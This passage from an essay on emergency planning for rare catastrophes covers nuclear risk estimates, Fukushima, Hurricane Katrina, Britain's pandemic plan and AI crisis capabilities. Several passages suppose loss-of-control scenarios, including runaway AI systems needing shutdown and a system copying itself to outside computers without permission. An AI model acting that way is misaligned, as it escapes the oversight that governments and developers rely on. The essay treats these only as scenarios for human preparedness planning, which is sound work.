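Three axes give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the more severe when several fit. (Eight scenarios in each of four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another.) The aim is variety, because a list that people assemble by hand tends to reflect their current worries. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a 2007 American list of target capabilities involved terrorism.

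The axes don't include speed, although timing is part of any planning basis. Individual AI scenarios have timescales, but the method doesn't ensure that the library includes both a crisis that unfolds in an hour and one that takes a year.

The second step is to list 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with something to act on, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". For each capability in each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. To keep the ratings comparable, they divide the scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which a well-intentioned government would know it needed the capability, agree to use it, and be able to do so.

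In the last step, a government picks a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, the score of capability $c$ is

$$\frac{\text{scenarios in which } c \text{ helps without severe side effects}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

The other rules count only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, that have no drawbacks beyond the money and effort they require, or that have no substitute, either in general or in scenarios that threaten human existence.

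The team piloted the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so the paper suggests that a government could start on them before deciding which risks it cares about most. This agreement is partly due to the design of the rules, because four of the five count capabilities that are only partly effective and differ mostly in their other requirements. Under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions fell to one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing deployed AI systems led with nine (32%).

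Loss of control looked hardest to improvise for. The gap between needing a capability and being able to improvise it was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber, where existing institutions could take on some of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them worked. On those ratings, a government that built only half the list might gain very little.

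Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination, which they consider cheap. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their existing contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. They should also share the scenario library with allies and revise it when agreed warning signs appear. This work could be done as part of the British and American capability assessments, though no British body is currently responsible for it.

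These recommendations seem sensible even if the pilot's numbers are wrong, which they may be. The researchers did the rating themselves, at most twice per capability, and say the ranking is tentative. Nobody has rated the other 52 capabilities or tried the method with a large panel of experts. The researchers tried using language models as raters but say the models would need checking against expert judgement first. The matrix also assumes a generically competent government, so it can't show which capabilities a particular country lacks. It doesn't specify when to start building capabilities or how to divide a budget among them.

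Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the ranking neutral either. Every scenario counts equally, so adding five more about biology would raise the scores of the capabilities they require. The paper acknowledges that the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the ranking. A planner who distrusts probability estimates might reasonably prefer this method, but whoever chooses the scenarios still decides how much each kind of disaster counts.

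### What ordinary disasters don't pay for

Mengesha and colleagues' ratings show whether a government needs a capability but not how much of it, so planners still need scenarios to set the amount. The county planner can justify some buses from floods and spills alone, but the number of buses depends on how many people might have to leave. If the planner drops the reactor accident from the list, the shelter target falls from 40,000 people to 3,000. Extra hospital capacity also depends on the scenario. The 2026 British register assumes that a pandemic from an unknown pathogen could make up to half the population ill, and a plan that assumed a quarter would provide for half as many patients. Planners therefore still have to decide which rare events to include when they set quantities.

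Shared capabilities can also fail together. According to the British guide, a total power failure would quickly disrupt water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Alerting, hospitals and buses would all suffer at once, even where each had coped well with ordinary emergencies.

Some catastrophes also require capabilities that no ordinary disaster does. Responders don't need iodine tablets in a flood or the power to shut down a data centre in an epidemic. Mengesha and colleagues compared scenarios that threatened human existence with global catastrophes that did not, and found four capabilities that appeared only in the first group. These were the containment of computing hardware, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that built only the capabilities common to many scenarios would lack these four in the worst cases.

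Defenders of capability-based planning can reply that planners find such gaps by using a varied set of scenarios, as happened in the AI pilot. FEMA's test should also reveal them, since if only one scenario requires an ability, that scenario challenges it the most. This is a good answer as long as the set includes the rare scenario. Planners can add one with little effort and without first estimating its probability.

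Spending on a capability needed only in a rare catastrophe is harder to justify, because the cost can't be spread across common hazards. Suppose a specialist team for shutting down runaway AI systems would cost $5 million a year and prevent 1% of a $10 trillion loss. The team is worth having if the yearly chance of needing it is above one in 20,000, so the planner still has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

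## Whether the probability of a very rare event can be trusted

A county planner who applies a probability cut-off relies on someone's estimate of how likely an accident is. If the analyst's model gives an accident a yearly chance of one in ten million and the true chance is one in 10,000, the planner will drop the accident even though they applied the cut-off correctly. The other positions depend less on the estimate. Planning for the worst case requires only that the accident could happen, and a graded plan based on a bad estimate might omit the bus contract but still include the list of reception centres.

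### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. It can't fully allow for its own undiscovered mistakes. Let $m$ be the probability that the calculation gives, $e$ the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and $q$ the probability of the disaster if it is flawed. The total probability $p$ then has two parts, one for a sound argument and one for a flawed one:

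$$p = (1 - e)\,m + e\,q$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

$$p = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Under the break-even rule, a plan that would avoid $10 billion in losses is worth $10,000 a year instead of $10.

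The correction changes some estimates much more than others. The table still uses a one in 1,000 chance of disaster given a flawed model, and treats all the figures as yearly.

| Model's figure | Total if 1 model in 1,000 is flawed | Total if 1 in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
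| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding the error term barely changes an estimate of one in 10,000, but a model's figure hardly affects the total if it is far below one in a million. On these assumptions, no single model could justify dropping an accident under a cut-off of one in ten million, because the error term alone is at least ten times the cut-off.

The chance that an analysis contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a medical database would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong. Physicists also make errors when the stakes are high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, yielded 15 megatons instead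 of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

The other input, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate and matters just as much. According to the essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a flaw should move people back towards what they would have believed without the model. For a ticket in a billion-ticket lottery, they would still believe the chance of winning was one in a billion, so the possibility of error doesn't change the estimate. For a new reactor, the planner could fall back on the accident rate of older reactors, which is much higher than one in a million.

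A flaw in a risk estimate doesn't always mean that the danger is greater than estimated. Physicists had put the chance of the Brookhaven accelerator turning the Earth into strange matter below two in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

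One objection to Ord and colleagues is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument is certain. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the risk that comes from flawed reasoning. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Physicists used two arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of dense stars ruled out dangerous ones. A tiny probability from a single argument adds little assurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster, which is far smaller than any plausible chance that the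 reasoning behind it is wrong.

Model error also changes how many accidents to expect. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years under the one-in-a-billion model. There will almost certainly be no accident if the model is right, but about four should be expected if the true yearly chance per reactor is one in 1,000. A planner who sees one accident should therefore conclude that the model is almost certainly wrong, and revise the plans for every site that relied on it.

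### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power provides the best test of such estimates. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic release at around one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the commission's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

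The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation that took 60 people three years. The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the valve faults, pump faults and human errors that could cause it. Analysts estimate the chance of each small failure from data and multiply these chances along the branches.

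In a made-up example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the main pump and its backup each fail one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three failures coincide and the core melts once in ten million years. But if whatever disables the main pump also disables the backup one time in ten, the core melts about once in a million years. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and a typical example is a flood in a room that houses both pumps.

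The study added up the sequences and estimated a core-melt frequency of one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It put the uncertainty at a factor of five in each direction, giving a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. Reactors of the kind it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, far too short a record to test any of these figures. The study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had covered every accident sequence, but judged it unlikely that a missing one would change the result significantly.

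The NRC asked outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study was too pessimistic in giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and too optimistic about failures of several parts from a common cause. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis said he thought the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, agreed about the uncertainty.

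Defenders of the study disputed the size of the problem. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's probabilities were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. For core melts, that would mean a best estimate of one in 240,000 and a ceiling of about one in 5,000. But it also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint.

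In January 1979 the commission accepted the review and said in a policy statement that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). It told its staff that when they compared nuclear risks with others, they should mention how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". The task force behind the ten-mile zone had used the study's core-melt figure in 1978, but the zone did not depend on that figure being right.

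Ten weeks after the statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A routine malfunction led to a stuck valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The 1975 study had identified minor upsets, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The model's ranking of accidents was therefore useful even though its overall estimate was doubtful. This supports using such models to choose which accidents to study, but not to drop an accident altogether.

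### How many meltdowns to count

*Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by the campaign group WISE International, counts severe accidents at five commercial reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the 1975 estimate. The page also quotes Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who said a broader definition of core damage could raise the rate to one per 1,400.

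How inaccurate the 1975 study appears depends on how many accidents are counted. The last two columns below give the chance of at least that many accidents, first at the study's central estimate and then at the top of its range, assuming that the accidents are independent of one another.

| What to count | Accidents | Reactor-years | At 1 in 20,000 | At 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 0.1% | 32% |
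| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 4% | 72% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | about 15,000 | 17% | 89% |
| American reactors only | 1 | about 4,000 | 18% | 63% |

The first row makes the central estimate look worse than it should, since one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. There is also a case for leaving out Chernobyl, because the 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors and the Soviet design was very different. With both adjustments, the record is compatible with the central estimate, though it fits the top of the range better. The record rules out much more optimistic claims about the world's reactors as a group. If the rate were one meltdown in ten million reactor-years, the chance of even one meltdown by now would have been only about 0.15%.

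Defenders of plant models object to this kind of counting. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, distinguishes global statistics, which count whole-plant accidents, from risk models, which combine identified accident scenarios with evidence about components. Pooling the accidents treats a reactor built in 1970 and one built in 2015 as interchangeable, and ignores everything operators fixed in between. Component failures also provide far more data than meltdowns because they are more common.

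Defenders of the estimates can add that later models include the failures seen so far. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a full-scope model as one that covers external events such as floods and earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, and the combined risk from several reactors at one site. Such a model is clearly better than one that omits tsunamis, but including past failures doesn't show that it covers the next unexpected one.

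The formula can combine both kinds of evidence. Suppose a model gives a new reactor a yearly core-melt chance of one in ten million, but the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the reactor is no safer than the historical rate of one in 3,000. The combined yearly chance is then about one in 300,000. To get it below one in a million, the planner would have to put the chance that the model is badly wrong below about 1 in 370, which seems hard to justify for a design that nobody has operated.

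Sakurai (2023) reports that Japan's government inquiry into Fukushima accepted multiplying probability by consequence for ordinary machinery and buildings, but wanted a new approach to preparing for any disaster that could devastate a broad area, "regardless of its probability of occurrence". Ignoring probability protects a plan against an overconfident model, but gives the planner no way to divide a budget among several such disasters.

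### A test of evidence

American environmental law once had a test that didn't require an estimate of frequency. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, wrote a rule for cases where important information was missing and was too expensive or impossible to obtain. An agency that wanted to go ahead anyway had to include a "worst case analysis" in its study and indicate how likely the worst case was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo.

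Critics complained that an agency could always imagine something worse, and in 1986 the council replaced the requirement. The new rule required an agency to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts using generally accepted methods. It had to consider catastrophic impacts "even if their probability of occurrence is low", but its analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence, not pure conjecture, and stay within reason. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989.

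The fusion guidance described earlier, DOE (1996), cites this rule for its requirement that a severe accident be scientifically possible. It also notes that the Department of Energy's documents at the time set no minimum frequency for such accidents, but that analysts learn little from studying extremely infrequent ones.

TEPCO's 2008 tsunami projection might well have passed the 1986 test, since it relied on a published assessment by a government research body. The test's weakness is that somebody still has to decide which evidence is credible. The test also governed what agencies had to analyse in an environmental study, and did not require anyone to prepare for the disaster.

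The rule no longer applies across the government because the council issued an interim rule in February 2025 removing all its environmental review regulations, effective that April. The law still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but each agency now uses its own procedures to decide how to treat unlikely catastrophes.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The published probabilities for AI are judgements, not based on fault trees. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers must work with rough and contested estimates when doing nothing is also a choice.

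The most detailed comparison comes from a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a follow-up in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the risk at length, and neither side persuaded the other. The table converts each median forecast to a yearly chance by spreading it evenly over the years to 2100.

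| Event by 2100 | Group | Median forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 1 in 3,600 |
| | AI experts | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Sceptical group | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 |
| | Concerned group | 20% | 1 in 350 |

A larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, taken in 2023, found a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. These forecasts all predate the AI systems of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, so nobody knows how accurate they are about 2100. The experts' estimates may be too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

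Even so, the sceptics' median is about 16 times higher than a cut-off of one in a million a year, and it is also above the minimum of roughly one in 100,000 that British officials once used. Either threshold would therefore keep AI catastrophe in the planning basis on either group's median, and the disagreement is mostly about how much to spend. The specialist shutdown team in the previous section was worth its cost if the yearly chance of needing it was above one in 20,000. If both groups treat an existential catastrophe as the event the team would respond to, only the concerned group should want to pay for it.

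A planner could take a weighted average of the groups' forecasts, as the model-error formula does for a sound model and a flawed one. Giving the concerned group only 10% of the weight produces a total of about 2.1%, nearly all of it from that group's forecast. The total therefore depends heavily on the weight chosen, and a group could gain influence simply by naming a higher number. The weight should be based on each group's evidence and forecasting record.

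*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies disclose what they would do if a disaster began, which they can do even though they may never agree on its probability. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file the signs that would make it act, the actions it would take and the resources it had committed. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to shut down a system.

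Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. One proposed remedy is a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. Disclosure takes few enough resources to be justified at either group's probability estimate. But it doesn't remove the disagreement, because a company that considers the disaster very unlikely will presumably put fewer resources into its plan.

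### What would settle the argument

A very low meltdown probability would take too long to confirm by counting accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that meltdowns happen less than once in a million reactor-years would take about three million reactor-years without one. With 440 reactors operating, that is about 6,800 years.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on smaller, more common events. A model of core melts also predicts near misses, such as the loss of every cooling system but one. If it predicts one near miss every 500 reactor-years, 440 reactors should have about nine in a decade. If they had thirty, analysts could tell that the model was badly wrong without waiting for a core to melt. Analysts could also ask a separate team to build a second model from scratch, and pay a third team to look for accidents that both had missed. If the models agreed and near misses were about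 as frequent as predicted, a planner could reasonably trust a cut-off closer to the models' figures.

The equivalent for AI would be to name lesser incidents in advance, such as a system copying itself to outside computers without permission, and ask both groups how often they expect them. The follow-up study looked for questions of this kind whose answers would be known by 2030. Even the answers to the best questions would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups, because much of their disagreement was about what happens over the rest of the century.

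Planners can meanwhile look for measures that both groups should support. On the sceptics' median estimate, a measure that would avoid $1 billion of loss is worth up to about $15,600 a year. That is enough to keep an up-to-date list of whom to call at each AI developer and cloud company, provided the calls would prevent that much damage.

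## Whether plans for rare disasters work, and what they cost

The break-even rule depends on the probability of a disaster and on $L$, the loss that a plan would avoid. Nearly every value of $L$ so far has been an assumption. $L$ is hard to measure because planners rarely use a plan for a rare disaster, and when they do, nobody can rerun the disaster without the plan.

People who would plan in detail only for moderate accidents rely on the 1978 American task force's claim that responders can expand such plans for larger ones. People who would plan for the worst case doubt this, but they have to show that a plan for a catastrophe would help. Some evidence on both claims comes from Japan's 2011 nuclear accident, when the evacuation extended much farther than anyone had prepared for. When Covid-19 reached Britain, the country had a plan for a different pandemic. Louisiana had only half finished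 its plan for a storm almost the same as Hurricane Katrina when Katrina struck.

### The evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi

As conditions at the plant worsened, the Japanese government ordered people within 3 km to leave, then those within 10 km, then 20 km, according to Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line*. People also had to leave a heavily contaminated area farther out to the northwest. The International House of Japan (2026) counted 160,000 residents away from their homes at the peak. Toyoaki Sawano, a surgeon in Fukushima, says in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that there had been no plans for so large a release.

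About 3,000 people were in the seven hospitals and 34 homes for the elderly within 20 km of the plant. Futaba Hospital was 4.5 km away. On March 12, five large buses took away 209 people. The authorities then believed that everyone had left the town, but about 230 bedridden patients were still there, according to *It was not radiation that caused the deaths of over 600 people* (Ikeda, 2012).

During the rescue, officials who had overseen one group of soldiers left before the next group arrived, without telling it how many patients remained. The second group left 35 people behind in an annex and came back for them on March 16. Nakagawa (2021), in *Abandoned at Futaba Hospital*, counted at least 45 deaths among the patients and the residents of a nearby retirement home. The first row below uses the hospital's own, slightly higher count, as reported in *Many Fukushima hospital patients died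 during botched rescue operation*.

| Who the count covers | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Futaba Hospital and the retirement home | To the end of March 2011 | 50 |
| Patients from three hospitals | First three months | 60 |
| Evacuees over 65 | About one year | Nearly 1,500 |
| All "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture | To March 2020 | 2,301 |

These counts overlap, so they can't be added. The second comes from Sawano. The third comes from *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, which attributes many of the early deaths to interrupted medical care, with causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. The last, from the International House of Japan, includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami.

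"Disaster-related death" is also a legal category. The family applies for compensation, and a local committee decides whether the death qualifies. Committees have no uniform standard and sometimes decide without a medical evaluation. The total could therefore include people who would have died anyway and miss people whose families abandoned their applications.

Studies of particular groups are more informative. According to *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, 48% of the hospital patients studied died within nine months. Many were already very ill, so that percentage doesn't show how many deaths the evacuation caused. The article also cites a study of nursing-home residents whose mortality was about 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before the earthquake.

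### Larger zones or fewer evacuations

Campaigners for larger planning zones cite Fukushima because the evacuation had to reach 20 km and nobody had prepared for that, while opponents cite the deaths among evacuees. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (Specter, 2013) argued that radiation caused no early deaths, while excessive evacuation and long sheltering caused more than 1,100. Specter wanted American plans to stop providing for mass evacuation of the whole ten-mile zone.

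He noted that the three damaged reactors began releasing radioactive material roughly 13, 42 and 70 to 80 hours after they shut down, and that together they released about 3% of their radioactive iodine. He also argued that the risk of early death from radiation almost always ends within two miles. But his figure of 1,100 comes from a commentary on the benefits of low-level radiation, and he did not address when people could return to contaminated land. Contamination kept many of Fukushima's evacuees away long after the first few days.

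*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* provides a more careful comparison. It covers 191 residents and 184 staff at three nursing homes, and converts deaths from evacuation and from radiation into days of lost life expectancy.

| Scenario | Source of the loss | Person-days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried evacuation on March 22, as happened | Moving the residents | 11,000 |
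| Prepared evacuation on June 20 | Radiation until then | 27 |
| Everyone receives 20 mSv | Radiation | 1,100 |
| Everyone receives 100 mSv | Radiation | 5,800 |

Residents lost an average of about 58 days of life expectancy because of the hurried move. A dose of 100 mSv, the level at which Ontario's 2017 plan called for evacuation, would have taken about 15 days per person, so leaving in a hurry was much worse for them than staying would have been, even at that dose. The result doesn't apply to families with children, who can travel by bus with little risk and have decades in which to develop cancer. The 27 person-days also leave out any deaths that a prepared evacuation would have caused.

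The method of evacuation seems to have mattered a great deal. Japan's Self-Defense Force transported patients from hospitals 20 to 30 km from the plant, and no deaths were reported among them, according to *Emergency hospital evacuation from a hospital within 5 km radius*. Mortality rose among nursing-home residents who left the same area voluntarily. This is weak evidence because hospital patients and nursing-home residents differ in many ways, but it suggests that medically staffed vehicles and a prepared destination save lives.

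The main problem at Futaba was that nobody had arranged ambulances and beds for the hospital's patients, rather than the size of the zone. A 20 km zone would not have helped them without those arrangements. The hospital was 4.5 km from the plant, which would put it inside Ontario's detailed zone and the American ten-mile zone, but outside the two-mile zones at the lower end of the NRC's 2026 proposal.

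The nursing homes beyond 20 km are a problem for Specter's side because they emptied even though the evacuation order did not cover them. Keeping a place outside the evacuation zone therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stay. A home that loses its staff or food deliveries may have to move its residents whatever the radiation level. Planners could prepare such homes to hold out for several weeks, which might require a larger planning zone but result in a smaller evacuation.

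A plan for moving or sheltering patients would not need to cost much. Suppose it would have saved 50 lives, and that a life is valued at $10 million, roughly in line with US practice. Then $L$ is $500 million, and at a yearly chance of one in 10,000 the plan is worth $50,000 a year, enough to pay someone to keep agreements with ambulance services and distant hospitals up to date. At a yearly chance of one in a million, it is worth $500 a year.

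### Britain's influenza plan

The British government had put a severe pandemic in its planning basis long before 2020. Baroness Hallett's public inquiry into the country's handling of Covid-19 heard 68 witnesses for its first report and concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*). The government had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, and virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

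The scenario already allowed for far more deaths than Covid-19 went on to cause, so a still deadlier influenza scenario would have made little difference. Hallett criticises the strategy for covering only one type of pandemic and paying too little attention to preventing spread. It also neglected the economic and social effects of the response. The country had no scalable system for testing, contact tracing and isolation.

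The assumptions behind a scenario determine what planners buy. If planners assume that a disease will infect most people whatever the government does, they will spend on treatment and on coping with deaths, and will see little reason to hire many contact tracers. If a disease then arrives that tracing might slow, they will have too few tracers. A planning basis should therefore specify how a disaster spreads and which measures could stop it, as well as how many people it might kill.

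Hallett also found that health and social care were running close to capacity, if not beyond it, in normal times. Responders need spare staff and beds to extend a plan, and a hospital that is full in an ordinary winter has few of either.

Her findings don't show how much a better plan would have saved. She wrote that better preparation may have prevented some of the human and financial cost, and that the cost of neglecting preparedness vastly outweighs the money spent on it. The first claim is cautious and very likely true. The second might be true of a tracing system, but not of everything a department could label as preparedness.

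Hallett recommended that each of the UK's four governments set up a single Cabinet-level committee for such emergencies, chaired by its leader or deputy leader. She gave them six months to respond, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published her update on January 17, 2025, after they had responded. The government's move to plan for all five routes of transmission addresses the narrowness she criticised.

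### Hurricane Pam

Louisiana officials saw the need to plan for a disaster like Katrina years before it happened. After Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment in 1998, they decided that they needed a plan for a direct hit. They asked FEMA for money in August 2000. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's later report on Katrina, describes how budget problems and staff reassignments held up the money until 2004.

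More than 300 officials then spent eight days in July 2004 responding to an imaginary storm called Pam, a slow Category 3 hurricane that flooded the city. In the scenario, 67,000 people died, 200,000 to 300,000 needed evacuation after the storm struck, and hospital generators ran out of fuel. Katrina came ashore 13 months later. It passed about 15 miles east of the city and killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Far fewer people died than in the scenario, but the city flooded, people were stranded and hospitals failed, as they had in the exercise.

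The officials had much less success in getting resources:

- When FEMA judged the proposed exercise too expensive, the state cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA witnesses said that other studies and plans already covered it.
- The exercise also left out the possibility that the levees would break, and assumed that water would only flow over them, as Senator Susan Collins noted in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006).
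- FEMA postponed a follow-up meeting in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel.
- When officials finally met to discuss transport in July 2005, they estimated that the planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

The participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them. FEMA received a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck.

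The unfinished plan still helped. Rescue crews followed its method of bringing people to the nearest dry ground, and doctors used the medical screening centres it proposed. The president of the company that wrote the drafts told senators that the drafts had saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but most participants agreed that the drafts were useful. However, crews left many people on dry ground for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them farther. The response failed at the step officials had prepared for least, as one would expect if detailed planning works, though moving tens of thousands of people may also be harder to improvise than setting up a medical screening centre.

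FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to Pam by August 2005. Justifying another $15,000 did not require a precise probability. If a finished transport plan would have saved only 20 lives and the storm had a yearly chance of one in 100, the plan was worth $2 million a year. *Hurricane Katrina* reports that FEMA's director at the time, Michael Brown, had repeatedly told White House officials that the agency could not handle a catastrophe and needed more resources. The problem was well known and included in a planning scenario, but nobody paid for the solution.

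### Fantasy documents

Some plans couldn't work however much was spent on them. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke called these "fantasy documents". In them, an organisation promises to control a disaster that nobody knows how to control, which reassures the organisation as well as the public.

Clarke thought of the term while studying the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In Valdez, Alaska, he found a plan for a nuclear attack on the town but none for a large spill. The oil industry did have spill plans for the area. Under one plan, which he describes in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, skimmers would collect 1,000 of 4,000 barrels spilled and crews would recover another 1,500 from the shore, for a total of 63%. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he wrote that no response on open water had ever achieved it.

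The industry's planners got such figures by taking assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applying them to a huge spill at sea. A plan for moderate spills did not extend to a very large one. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, describes electricity companies doing something similar when they based their nuclear accident plans on plans for storms and other natural disasters. Clarke's objection also applies to the 1978 task force's evidence that responders could extend a plan, because some of that evidence came from chemical releases and dam failures.

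His examples, together with Katrina, suggest some signs that an outsider could look for:

- The plan contains precise figures, but no past event supports them.
- Its assumptions come from smaller or easier emergencies.
- Nobody has tried the critical steps at full size or in realistic conditions.
- It lists equipment without the people to operate it, like the New Orleans buses.
- It doesn't name any conditions under which it would fail.

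The Pam plan was not a fantasy by the last of these tests, because its writers openly expected the storm to overwhelm the state. It was honest but underfunded, and more money could have fixed it. The same money would do little for a plan to skim oil off a rough sea. For such a plan, the honest choice is to spend the money on preventing the spill or to admit publicly that people near the coast are bearing a risk.

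In an interview with Grist (2010), Clarke said that anyone describing a realistic worst case for an offshore spill would have to concede that little could be done. Companies and regulators have reasons to avoid admitting this. After one of Clarke's talks, a man told him privately that "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it". Guillén adds that these plans come out of conflict among companies, agencies, courts and protest groups. A campaign that gets a rare disaster into the planning basis could therefore end up with a fantasy document.

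It is less clear whether such documents do harm. Guillén complains that Clarke sometimes treats them as having no effect and sometimes argues that they make people less vigilant and weaken prevention. Guillén suspects the second view is right. British experience gives it some support, since in 2019 people in the UK and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. But that mistaken belief doesn't prove that officials would have prepared better without the plan, and Clarke himself describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

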